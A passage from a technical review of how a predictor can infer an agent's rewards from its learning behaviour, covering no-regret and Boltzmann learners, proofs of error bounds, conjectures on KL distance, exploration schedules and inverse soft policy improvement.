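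They applied this to large sellers on Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones, and estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per phone, substantially lower than those of a centralised reseller. The estimate depends on the sellers competing. If their pricing software had learned to keep prices high together, each seller could have gained by undercutting the others, and an analyst who assumed low regret would mistake part of the markup for higher costs. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend the method for markets with many sellers.

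Regulators might use the same reasoning to detect collusion, by checking whether a seller's prices are consistent with low regret, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that an opponent can manipulate a seller into charging more than the competitive price even when the seller's algorithm does as well as the best fixed price. They therefore test a stricter measure of regret, and judge a seller by the highest regret compatible with the data.

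Two papers apply similar ideas to players who are near an equilibrium rather than learning. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, choose the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could gain by changing their actions. In a model of competing firms, this method stayed accurate on noisy data where an older one failed. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed play and works out how many observations this requires.

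### Paying the learner

If the environment doesn't supply changing prices, the predictor can create them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that a predictor who can pay a learner for her choices can recover all the differences between her rewards, whichever no-regret algorithm she uses.

Raising the payment for comedies until the viewer switches to them can fail to reveal how much she values them, because earlier payments still influence her choices. Also, if she has done better so far than she would have with any fixed choice, her regret is negative, and she can then choose badly for a long time without breaking the no-regret condition.

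Zhang and colleagues instead start by paying 1 for every genre. After each choice, they slightly lower the payment for the genre she chose and raise the others, keeping the total the same. As long as one genre's reward plus payment is higher than the rest, a learner with low regret will favour it, and its payment will fall. If her rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the average payments approach 0.65, 0.85, 1.05 and 1.45, so that reward plus payment is 1.55 for every genre. Documentaries need a payment 0.80 higher than thrillers, so her reward for thrillers is 0.80 higher.

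With m actions and a regret of at most C√T, the method needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds to estimate the differences to within ε. Any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, because with fewer, the learner's permitted regret per round would be large enough to hide differences of that size. The guarantee requires the learner to have low regret about rewards and payments combined. A viewer who watches thrillers whatever the service pays her doesn't meet this condition, even if thrillers are her favourite.

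Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduce the dependence on the number of actions from m³ to m for a single player. With 100 actions, that is a factor of 10,000, leaving constants aside. They also extend the approach to games with several stages, where the predictor sees only the path that play took. But they assume that a player learns separately in each context the predictor announces, starting from scratch when the context is new. A designer could build software that learns this way, but a person would probably remember what she had learned in earlier contexts.

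## What can be inferred from a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy?

A predictor can recover the gaps between rewards without using prices or payments if the learner keeps making mistakes and makes serious ones less often than mild ones, as a Boltzmann learner does by definition. The predictor has to know the learner's rationality parameter β, and the guarantees weaken quickly when there is an action the learner hardly ever takes.

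### A learner who never stops erring

In the stateless version, the learner has an estimate R̂ₜ of her rewards in round t and picks each action with a probability p̂ₜ(a) proportional to exp(β × R̂ₜ(a)). Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep β fixed and assume that her estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that

Σₜ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α between 0 and 1. For a no-regret learner, f limited the reward she lost. Here it limits how wrong her beliefs are.

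A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β is a no-regret learner only if all her actions are equally good. Suppose she has two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, and β = 2. Even when she knows both rewards exactly, she takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9 percent. She loses about 119 units of reward in every 1,000 rounds, so her average regret never vanishes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that a fixed β models an inability to choose the best action reliably, not exploration or learning.

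They also assume the convergence rather than derive it from a rule for updating the estimates. In a stateless problem, a simple rule works. Suppose there are m actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner estimates each action's reward by the average she has received from it so far. She then chooses every action with probability at least 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^β), so she keeps sampling all of them. Even if the rewards are random, her errors shrink roughly like 1/√t, and their sum over T rounds grows roughly like √T.

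Convergence is harder to prove in environments with states. The standard example of a learning rule is *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of every action-value and adjusts it slightly after each step. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) studies a version that acts on its current estimates, through a softmax combined with some purely random exploration, and finds that it fails to converge when both sources of randomness are switched off. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives the first bound on how much data classical Boltzmann Q-learning needs. The learner's error can shrink at nearly 1/√t, which would add up to nearly √T over T steps. But β rises over time in that analysis, so the result doesn't apply to a learner with a fixed β.

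### Reading rewards off the counts

The predictor's method, the *averaging strategy*, treats the learner's observed choice frequencies as if they were her final policy. If pₜ(a) is the share of earlier rounds in which she took action a, the predicted reward is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × [ln pₜ(a) − the average of ln pₜ over all actions] + σ/m.

The terms after the first logarithm only fix the zero point, so that the predicted rewards add up to σ.

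Suppose β = 2 and the learner takes one action 881 times and the other 119 times in 1,000 rounds. The inferred gap is ln(881/119)/2, or about 1.0, and with σ = 0 the predicted rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. If she had already finished learning, the standard error of the gap would be

1 / (2 × √(1,000 × 0.881 × 0.119)) ≈ 0.05.

The same calculation failed for the film viewer because the number of comedies she sampled did not depend on how much she liked them. With a Boltzmann learner, the estimate converges because the long-run share of comedies does depend on how much the learner likes them.

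Economists use the same method on sales data. In the simplest model of demand, a product's average value to buyers equals the logarithm of its market share minus the logarithm of the share of people who buy nothing. *Two Level Nested and Sequential Logit* (2025) derives a more general version, known as the Berry inversion, that corrects for groups of similar products.

The method breaks down when a count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The predicted rewards therefore exist only once the learner has tried every action, not from the second round onwards as the 2026 paper's definition states. Demand researchers often face the same problem. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) examines store data on canned tuna in which about 44 percent of the observed market shares are zero. Some analysts drop such observations,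 and others replace the zeros with a tiny positive number. That number is arbitrary, and its logarithm is a large negative number that can distort the rest of the analysis.

### Why the estimates converge

Proposition 5 bounds the error of the averaging strategy from the round t_e in which it first becomes usable. Write n = t − 1 for the number of choices the predictor has seen. With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in any predicted reward is at most

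(2 / (βκₜ)) × √(2 ln(2m(T − 1)/ε) / n) + f(n) / (κₜn)

in every round from t_e to T. Here κₜ is the smallest choice probability involved, either observed or true. The proposition adds these errors up over the rounds.

The proof compares the observed frequencies pₜ with the learner's final policy p*, the one she would follow if she knew her rewards. It does so using her average policy p̄ₜ, the average of the probabilities she used in the n rounds so far. The frequencies differ from p̄ₜ by chance, and p̄ₜ differs from p* because she was still learning.

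To bound the luck, take one action and score each round 1 if she chose it and 0 if she didn't. Then subtract the probability with which she was going to choose it. Given everything that happened before, this difference is zero on average, however much she has learned. The running total is therefore a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can drift:

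P(|pₜ(a) − p̄ₜ(a)| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−nδ²/2).

The usual inequality for polls and coin tosses requires independent draws, but this learner's choices aren't independent, because each one affects what she learns and so what she chooses next. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the martingale version still holds when the process that generates the data is itself learning. Adding up the chances of failure over all m actions and T − 1 rounds gives the square root in the bound.

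After 1,000 choices between two actions, with ε = 0.05, the frequencies are within 15 percentage points of the average policy. This margin is wider than necessary, since the standard error of the frequency in the example is only 1 point. A sharper form of the inequality halves the margin by using the fact that each difference lies in an interval of length 1, from −p to 1 − p.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define p̄ₜ both as the expected value of the observed frequency and as the average of the learner's policies, and they treat the two as equal. The two differ for a learner who responds to her own experience, because the average of her policies is random. The proof uses the average of the policies.

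The next part of the proof limits the effect of her mistaken beliefs. If no estimated reward is off by more than e, no choice probability is off by more than βe/2. With two actions this is easy to check. The probability of an action changes fastest when the odds are even, by β/4 per unit of the gap, and errors of e in opposite directions change the gap by 2e. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves the same constant for any number of actions and shows that no smaller one would do. Many earlier papers used a constant twice as large. Averaging over the rounds so far gives

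maxₐ |p̄ₜ(a) − p*(a)| ≤ (β/2) × f(n)/n.

It remains to turn errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. Both the predicted and the true rewards are logarithms of probabilities divided by β, so an error in a reward comes from an error in a logarithm. The slope of ln p is 1/p, which means that

|ln pₜ(a) − ln p*(a)| ≤ |pₜ(a) − p*(a)| / κₜ.

Subtracting the average logarithm can at most double the error, which brings the total factor multiplying all the earlier errors to 2/(βκₜ). In the error due to the learner's beliefs, the β in this factor cancels the β from the softmax step.

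The proof uses only the learner's choice probabilities and the limit on her errors, not the rewards she receives. The result therefore also holds when rewards are random and R*(a) is the average reward of action a, provided the errors in her estimates stay within the limit.

Learning can bias the estimate. For example, take the two actions with a true gap of 1 and β = 2, and suppose the learner's estimate of the gap in round t is 1 − 1/√t. She initially thinks the actions are equally good, and by round 100 she estimates a gap of 0.9. Her estimate of each reward is then off by 1/(2√t), which satisfies the limit for f(T) = √T. Over 1,000 rounds she takes the worse action about 134 times instead of 119, and the inferred gap is 0.94. The averaging strategy keeps the early rounds, so their influence fades only as later ones outnumber them. Discarding the first 500 would raise the inferred gap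 to 0.96 but increase the standard error from 0.05 to 0.07.

### What the √T result leaves out

If f(t) = √t, both parts of the bound shrink like 1/√t, apart from a logarithm, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore state the total error as

O(√(T ln(mT/ε))) + O(√T).

The average error per round goes to zero. For a no-regret learner with four actions, it could stay at 0.375 forever.

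This summary treats κ as a constant, but κ can be very small. With two actions, β = 2 and a gap of 1, it is at most 0.119. The bound on the largest error is then about 1.5 after 1,000 rounds, which is more than the gap the predictor is trying to measure, and it doesn't fall to 0.1 until about 330,000 rounds. The actual standard error of each reward after 1,000 rounds is only about 0.02, plus a bias of about 0.03 if the learner behaves as in the example above. With m actions, κ is at most 1/m, so a large number of actions also forces it to be small.

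Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Azuma–Hoeffding uses only the bound of 1 on each difference, but the frequency of a rare action varies much less than that of a common one. For an action with probability p, the standard error of ln pₜ(a) is about 1/√(np). An inequality that accounts for variance would therefore replace 1/κ with roughly 1/√κ in the part of the bound due to chance. In the example, that would reduce a factor of 8.4 to 2.9.

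Petriconi and colleagues face the same difficulty, because the function that converts probabilities back into beliefs becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Requiring a higher minimum probability makes their estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds, and almost no new rounds qualify once their learner has settled on a favourite. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never settles in this way, so a predictor can keep improving its estimates of even her rare choices.

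The total also leaves out the rounds before t_e, when the learner has not yet tried every action. With four actions, three worth 1 and one worth 0, a learner who knows these values takes the worst action 4.3 percent of the time at β = 2, so the predictor first sees it after about 23 rounds on average. Until then, the predictor can treat all four as equally good and be off by less than 1 each round. At β = 10, the average wait is about 66,000 rounds. In an episode of 10,000 rounds, there is an 86 percent chance that the learner never takes the worst action, in which case Proposition 5 covers none of the rounds.

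Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem when there are many actions and suggest that it may need a different kind of proof. After thousands of rounds in which the action is never tried, the predictor in the last example can still be fairly sure that it is much worse than the others, but the averaging strategy can't express this as a finite number.

### When there are states

With states, the learner applies a Boltzmann policy to her estimated action-values Q̂ₜ(s, a), and the averaging strategy works in each state separately. The predictor takes the frequencies of her choices in state s and converts them into action-values that add up to a fixed σ(s). (The formula printed in the paper has 1/m at the end where it should have σ(s)/m.)

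The learning assumption also applies to each state separately. If the learner has visited state s a total of N(s) times, her errors on those visits must add up to at most f(N(s)). This is demanding because the value of an action in s depends on the states it leads to, so she must learn about those states quickly enough for her estimates in s to improve with each visit to s.

In a state with N(s) visits, the argument for Proposition 5 gives an error of at most

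(2 / (βκₜ(s))) × √(2 ln(2|S|m(T − 1)/ε) / N(s)) + f(N(s)) / (κₜ(s)N(s)).

Proposition 6 multiplies this by the visit weight √(N(s)/(t − 1)) and sums it over states and rounds. The weight cancels the 1/√N(s) in the part due to chance, leaving 1/√(t − 1) for every state the learner has explored. If her errors in each state grow like √N(s), the same cancellation occurs in the other part, and the total is of order |S|√(T ln(|S|mT/ε)).

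Because of the weights, the predictor's error can be about ten times as large in a state with 100 visits as in one with 9,900 and still add the same amount to the total. The total can therefore be low even when the estimates are poor in most states, as long as the learner spends little time in those states.

Some states add nothing, because the sum for each state starts only when she has tried every action in it. A state with four actions and three visits is never included. The learner therefore doesn't have to be able to reach every state, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues present as an advantage, but this also limits what Proposition 6 can be used for. If one of the learner drivers who interested Ramponi and colleagues gets into a dangerous situation twice and then learns to avoid it, the proposition gives no guarantee about what a predictor can infer from that situation.

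The proof has a flaw that a small change can fix. It applies Azuma–Hoeffding after fixing the number of visits to a state, but in many environments that number depends on what the learner did there. Suppose one action keeps her in the state, the other takes her away for good, and she picks each with probability 1/2. If she visited exactly 20 times, she must have stayed 19 times and then left, so the observed frequency of staying is certain to be 95 percent. According to the proof, the chance of a deviation that large, given 20 visits, is at most 26 percent.

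We can repair the proof by bounding the deviation over her first n visits for every n from 1 to T − 1, then adding up the probabilities that each bound fails. This gives the same logarithm as before, so the proposition still holds. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) uses a version of the inequality that holds for all n at once, which would also work.

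Another problem is that the definition of Q* includes no discount factor. For a viewer who can watch a thriller worth 0.9 every evening, the best Q* would have to equal 0.9 plus itself, which is impossible for a finite number. Adding the number of evenings left to the state would solve this, but then she would visit each state at most once, and the predictor would have no repeated visits to average over. Adding a discount factor or measuring every reward relative to the best long-run average works better. The proof of Proposition 6 requires only that her estimates converge to Q*, however Q* is defined.

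### The two conjectures

Propositions 5 and 6 concern the largest error. For the KL distance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only conjectures. Conjecture 1 states that for a stateless Boltzmann learner, some method achieves a KL distance of

O(β√(mT)).

Conjecture 2 is that, in the setting with states, some method achieves a bound of O(β√T) times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The closest later work, by Petriconi and colleagues, has a different target and addresses neither conjecture.

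Much of Conjecture 1 follows from results already available, although the paper doesn't draw the connection. An error of at most e in every reward gives a KL divergence of at most β²e²/2. Proposition 5 makes e shrink like 1/√t when f(t) = √t, so e² shrinks like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t grows only like ln T. Once the frequencies have settled enough to treat κ as a constant, the KL distance is at most

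(1 + ln T) × (8 ln(2m(T − 1)/ε) + β²) / κ².

This bound grows roughly like the square of ln T, far more slowly than √T, but κ again makes it large. In the example with two actions and β = 2, it is about 156,000 for a million rounds, whereas β√(mT) is about 2,800. The logarithmic bound is smaller only after about 20 billion rounds.

A better approach avoids converting to rewards and back. Under the averaging strategy, the Boltzmann policy of the predicted rewards equals the observed frequencies, so the KL divergence measures how far these are from p*. Statisticians have studied this divergence for independent draws, which correspond to a learner that has finished learning. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, cites a bound of (m − 1)/n on its average for m actions and n choices, and proves that much larger values are very unlikely. With two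 actions and 1,000 choices, the divergence has at most a 0.12 percent chance of exceeding 0.01. Neither bound depends on the smallest probability in p*.

Summing (m − 1)/n over a million rounds gives about 15 for two actions, instead of 156,000. This total also includes the early rounds. The KL formula multiplies the logarithm of each predicted probability by the probability itself, and *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) adopts the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 is 0. The predictor can therefore give an untried action an extremely low reward while barely increasing the KL distance. The same prediction would have a very large error under the largest-error distance.

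A cruder argument, which is in neither paper, extends this to a learner who has not yet converged. Suppose her true and estimated rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

1. The KL divergence is at most the sum over actions of (pₜ(a) − p*(a))²/p*(a).
2. The variance of pₜ(a) around her average policy is at most the expected value of p̄ₜ(a), divided by n.
3. If her estimates are off by at most e, each of her choice probabilities is within a factor of exp(2βe) of its final value, however rare the action.

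When f(t) = √t, these facts together limit the expected divergence after n rounds to

[2m × e^(2β) + 2(e^(2β) − 1)²] / n.

The total again grows like ln T, with no κ and no missing rounds after the first, but the multiplier rises exponentially with β. For two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,650 at β = 1 and 88,000 at β = 2. Under Conjecture 1, the distance would grow at most in proportion to β, but that part of the conjecture remains open.

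The conjecture is false for slow learners, because its bound doesn't depend on f and the model allows any α below 1. Let α = 0.9 and β = 1, and suppose one of two actions is better by 0.5, but the learner believes for a million rounds that they are equally good. Her estimates are off by 0.25 each round, or 250,000 in total, which is just within the limit of 1,000,000^0.9, or about 251,000. She chooses at random throughout, so the predictor learns nothing about which action is better. Whether the first or the second action is better, the predictor sees the same behavior, so its KL distance must be at least 30,000 in one of these two cases, while β√(mT) is only about 1,400.

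For other values of T, a gap of 2T^(α−1) makes the unavoidable distance grow like T^(2α−1), which is faster than √T when α is above 3/4. The cruder argument above gives a matching upper limit, so for a fixed β and number of actions, a KL distance of order √T can be guaranteed if and only if α is at most 3/4.

With states, √T is the best possible rate even for a learner who knows everything from the start. Suppose the learner visits a state in the first round and never returns. The predictor has only one choice to learn from there, so its error at that state stays the same. The state's weight in round t is 1/√(t − 1), and these weights add up to about 2√T.

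Abdel Sadek and colleagues hoped that the conjectures would also settle the best-response distance, which they list as open for Boltzmann learners in their summary of results. In the stateless case, Proposition 5 settles it from round t_e onwards, with the same dependence on κ, because the reward lost by acting on a prediction is at most twice the prediction's largest error. The recommended action is the one she has taken most often, since it has the highest predicted reward. Copying her last action, which worked for a no-regret learner, would keep repeating her mistakes and lose 0.119 per round in the two-action example.

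## How does the learner's noise level change what it reveals?

Unlike a no-regret learner, a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β goes on making mistakes at a steady rate, and the predictor infers the gap from that rate. If two actions' rewards differ by Δ and she knows both exactly, she loses an average of

Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ))

per round. For a given β, this loss is never more than about 0.28/β, and it peaks when βΔ is near 1.3. Smaller gaps make her mistakes cheap, and larger gaps make them rare. (Where no source is named, the figures here and below are new calculations from the Boltzmann formula, not published results.)

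### How much noise is best?

Suppose the gap is 1, and the predictor knows β and watches 1,000 choices by a learner who has finished learning. If she takes the better action with probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap after n choices is about

√(1 / (n × p(1 − p))) / β.

| β | Share of mistakes | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.05 |
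| 5 | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.03% | usually undefined |

At β = 0.2 she chooses almost at random, taking the better action about 550 times. If the gap were 1.3 instead of 1, she would take it about 565 times, but luck often shifts the count by that much. At β = 8 she has a 72 percent chance of making no mistakes. If she makes none, the estimate requires the logarithm of zero. The predictor can still conclude with 95 percent confidence that the gap is at least 0.73, but it can't set an upper limit.

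The standard error is smallest when βΔ is about 2.4. The learner then makes a mistake 8 percent of the time, and after 1,000 choices the standard error is about 5 percent of the gap, whatever the gap's size. Because the best β depends on the gap, no single β is best for a learner with several actions. For example, the film viewer's rewards for thrillers, comedies, dramas and documentaries are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. At β = 12, we could estimate the gap between thrillers and comedies from a record of 1,000 films with a standard error of about 0.01, but there is only a 6 percent chance that the record would include a documentary. At β = 3.5, the standard error for the gap between thrillers and documentaries is about 0.05, which is close to the best possible, but the standard error for the gap between thrillers and comedies doubles to 0.02.

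Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a noisy agent can reveal more than a perfect one. In their example, one action is worth some whole number of units and the other is worth nothing. A perfect agent always takes the first action, whatever its value, but a Boltzmann agent takes it with a probability that is different for each value, so that probability identifies the value exactly. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. If the first action is worth 20 and β = 1, the Boltzmann agent takes the worthless action only about once in 485 million choices, and nobody could distinguish 20 from 21 by watching.

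Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with limited data, in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. The observer had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. With records 30 steps long, it did better watching an agent with β = 10 than watching a perfect one.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) calls this effect the blessing of bounded rationality. The paper studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In one example, one of the follower's actions is always worth 0.9 and the other 1. A perfectly rational follower never takes the first, so the leader can't learn how close the two values are. Experiments cited in the paper put people's β between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At β = 7.6, one of the estimates, a follower would take the slightly worse action 32 percent of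 the time. For β between 4 and 16, the payoff gap that choices reveal most accurately, relative to its size, is between 0.15 and 0.6.

### When the predictor doesn't know β

From choice frequencies alone, a predictor can infer only β times the gap in utility between two actions. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of thrillers chosen to comedies chosen is 0.4, and for thrillers to documentaries it is 1.6. If β is 1, the gaps are 0.4 and 1.6, and if β is 4, they are 0.1 and 0.4. In both cases documentaries fall short of thrillers by four times as much as comedies do. So a predictor that doesn't know β can still infer the ratios of the gaps, but not their scale. With only two actions there is just one gap, so the predictor learns only which action is better.

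We can predict what the viewer would watch if thrillers left the catalogue without knowing the scale, provided her β stays the same. We need the scale to compare her preferences with someone else's or with a sum of money. Price changes would reveal it, as they did in the auctions. If thrillers cost a dollar more and her log-odds of choosing a thriller over a documentary fall from 1.6 to 1.2, then β is 0.4 per dollar and a thriller is worth $4 more to her than a documentary.

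In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate β and the rewards together for two players with opposed interests. Payoffs in their model are weighted sums of known features, and they fix the scale by assuming that the weight vector has length 1. They fit the product of β and the weight vector by least squares, then divide the result by its length to get the weights. With N observations, the errors in both β and the weights shrink like 1/√N, provided the play isn't uniformly random and the features vary enough to tell the weights apart.

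In simulations by Virk and colleagues with 10,000 observations per game, the joint method's error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method given the correct β had an error of 0.14, which rose to 0.50 when it was given twice the correct β and to 1.04 when it was given half. Nearly all of the error in those last two cases is in scale, because doubling β halves the estimated weights and halving β doubles them, which alone produces errors of 0.5 and 1. The joint method avoids this problem only because it is given the true length of the weight vector, so it requires outside knowledge of that length instead of β. When it was given lengths from a tenth to ten times the true one, the direction of the weights stayed accurate and the estimate of β was off by the same factor as the length.

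*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use frequencies, because β is unknown. Players receive recommended actions and, when they deviate, choose at random among actions that are at least as good for them as the recommended one. If the recommendations vary suitably, knowing which deviations ever occur is enough to determine each player's rewards up to scale and zero point. Observing players who always choose their best action leaves more ambiguity.

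The ratios can be recovered only if β is the same for all the choices being compared. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that methods for training language models on people's judgements usually treat β as one fixed number, and proposes altering it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state. In that model, reward and β are both weighted sums of features, and only their product affects behaviour, so one person's choices don't show which weights belong to the reward and which to β. Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a reward function but differ in β. This works only because the model restricts the form of β. If β could be any function of the state, halving everyone's β in one state and doubling the rewards there would leave every choice probability unchanged.

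### Learners whose noise fades

Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that a Boltzmann policy could model exploration if β grew without limit, but they prove nothing about this case. Let β = c ln t in round t. The learner then takes the worse of two actions with probability

1 / (1 + t^(cΔ)).

With c = 1 and a reward gap of 0.5, her chance of a mistake is 1 in 11 in round 100 and 1 in 101 in round 10,000. If she knows her rewards, she makes about 190 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and loses about 95 units of reward. Her expected loss after T rounds is always below √T, so she is a no-regret learner.

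A predictor who knows the schedule can still recover the gap by counting mistakes. A gap of 0.4 would lead to about 394 mistakes, and a gap of 0.6 to about 94. Chance typically shifts the count by about 14, which gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.01. The predictor can't use the averaging strategy unchanged, because it divides by a single β. Dividing by the final value, 9.2, would give a gap of 0.43.

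The table compares learners that face a gap of 0.5 for 10,000 rounds. All the Boltzmann learners know their rewards, and the predictor knows their β or their schedule.

| Learner | Mistakes | Reward lost | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 0 | 0 | gap not revealed |
| Chooses at random for 464 rounds, then commits | 232 | 116 | gap not revealed |
| β = 2 | 2,689 | 1,345 | 0.011 |
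| β = 4.8 | 832 | 416 | 0.008 |
| β = ln t | 190 | 95 | 0.010 |
| β = 4 ln t | about 1 | about 0.5 | no reliable estimate |

The learner with β = ln t reveals the gap almost as precisely as the one with the best fixed β, and loses less than a quarter as much. She also loses less than the learner who explores and then commits, whose 232 mistakes give no information about the gap. With β = 4 ln t, the noise fades too fast for longer observation to help, because the learner makes about one mistake on average however long she plays. In general, a learner with β = c ln t keeps making mistakes only if cΔ is at most 1, where Δ is the gap.

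These standard errors would be too small if the learner had to learn from random rewards. If the worse action's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, then after 190 tries her estimate of their average has a standard error of 0.036. The predictor sees only choices based on that estimate, so it can't be expected to estimate the average more accurately than she does.

### When such a learner finds the best action

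A learner who doesn't know her rewards may also settle on the wrong action. In reinforcement learning, *Boltzmann exploration* means applying the softmax to the average reward the learner has received from each action so far. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that if β exceeds 2 ln t by a constant factor from the start, her regret can grow in proportion to T.

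Suppose one action always pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A learner with β = 4 ln t tries each once. If the better action pays 0, which happens 30 percent of the time, she returns to it in round t with probability only 1/(1 + t²). These probabilities shrink so fast that she has a 68 percent chance of never trying it again. At least 20 percent of such learners therefore lose an average of 0.2 per round forever. A predictor watching one of them would see someone who apparently never errs, and would rank the two actions in the wrong order.

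Slower schedules avoid this trap. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and c is at most 1, a learner with m actions takes each one with probability at least 1/(mt) in round t. The sum of 1/t grows without bound, so she tries every action infinitely often, her averages converge to the truth and her average loss goes to zero. The predictor can also recover every gap Δ in the long run, because cΔ is at most 1 for each of them. If c is above 1, a similar trap exists, in which an action that always gives slightly less than 1 replaces the one that gives 0.5.

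However, the slower schedules are inefficient. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that β must grow at least as fast as (ln t)/Δ for regret to grow only logarithmically, even if the learner knows her rewards. With β = ln t and a gap of 0.1, she still has a 28 percent chance of making a mistake in round 10,000, and it would take about 10²⁰ rounds for that chance to fall to 1 percent. The researchers conclude that no schedule in which β only rises is close to optimal in general.

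The paper gives a schedule that holds β at 1 for a long initial period and then raises it to about (ln t)/Δ. The learner must know the gap Δ and the length of the episode in advance. With two actions and a gap of 0.5, the initial period lasts about 3,200 of 10,000 rounds. The paper compares this schedule to exploring and then committing, but the two are quite different for a predictor because choices at β = 1 depend on the gap, unlike choices made purely to explore. If the learner's estimates were already accurate, a predictor could use 3,200 choices at β = 1 to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.04.

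Other repairs change what the choices reveal. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) adds short periods in which the learner tries every action equally often, and lets β grow like √t in between. This keeps regret close to logarithmic in the long run, although the constants in the bound are enormous for small gaps. But an observer learns nothing about the gaps from the equal trials, and the learner soon stops making other mistakes. With β = √t, a learner that already knew the gap was 0.5 would make about six mistakes in total outside the equal trials.

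Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, analyse a learner who takes action *a* with probability proportional to

exp(−N(a) × gap(a)² / (2σ²)),

where N(a) is how often she has tried the action, gap(a) is its estimated gap and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Her regret is asymptotically the lowest possible. If σ = 0.5 and an action has an estimated gap of 0.3 after 20 tries, she treats it exactly as a Boltzmann learner with β = 12 would. After 40 tries, she treats it as one with β = 24 would. The predictor can count the tries, so if it also knows σ and can estimate the probabilities, it can work out her estimated gaps. An observer who assumed a constant β would think that the action was getting worse.

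According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), softmax learners also converge on the best action if they adjust the numbers inside the softmax by small steps after each reward. Those numbers don't estimate the rewards and keep moving apart as the learner becomes more certain, so dividing the logarithms of her choice frequencies by a fixed β wouldn't give her reward gaps.

### Mistakes that don't depend on the gap

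Noise helps only if its amount depends on the gap in a way the predictor knows. An *ε-greedy* learner, for example, might choose at random in 16.6 percent of rounds and take the best action in the rest. With two actions, she makes a mistake 8.3 percent of the time, the same as a Boltzmann learner at the best noise level. But her mistake rate would be the same whether the other action were slightly worse or terrible. A predictor who took her for a Boltzmann learner with β = 2.4 would infer a gap of 1 in either case.

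Behaviour can also reveal preferences without any randomness. The learner who drops actions by successive elimination follows a fixed rule, and the timing of her decisions reveals the gaps. Chan and colleagues found something similar in a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane while keeping up speed. The observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if the weight was small but swerved off the road to overtake if it was large enough. This gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the weight.

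## What can be inferred from the successive steps of learning?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two assumptions restrict where a learner is heading, but not how she gets from one policy to the next. If a predictor knows how she improves, it can infer what she wants from the change between two policies, even if both are bad.

### Inverting one improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy is a Boltzmann policy for the values of the old one. The learner first works out what each action is worth if she goes on behaving as she does now. Her current policy is π₁, and her values include a bonus for keeping her choices random:

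Q₁(s, a) = R*(s, a) + γ × E[Q₁(s′, a′) − (1/β) ln π₁(a′|s′)].

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action π₁ picks there. She then moves to the policy

π₂(a|s) = exp(β × Q₁(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to one. This is a *soft policy improvement*.

A predictor that knows both policies can reverse the step. Taking logarithms gives

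Q₁(s, a) = (1/β) ln π₂(a|s) + h(s),

where h(s) = (1/β) ln Z(s) is unknown but the same for every action in a state. Substituting this into both sides of the first equation and rearranging gives

R*(s, a) − h(s) + γE[h(s′)] = (1/β) × (ln π₂(a|s) + γE[KL(s′)]).

KL(s′) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state. It appears because it equals the average of ln π₁ − ln π₂ over the choices π₁ makes. The predictor can compute everything on the right side of the equation. The left side is the true reward plus potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy.

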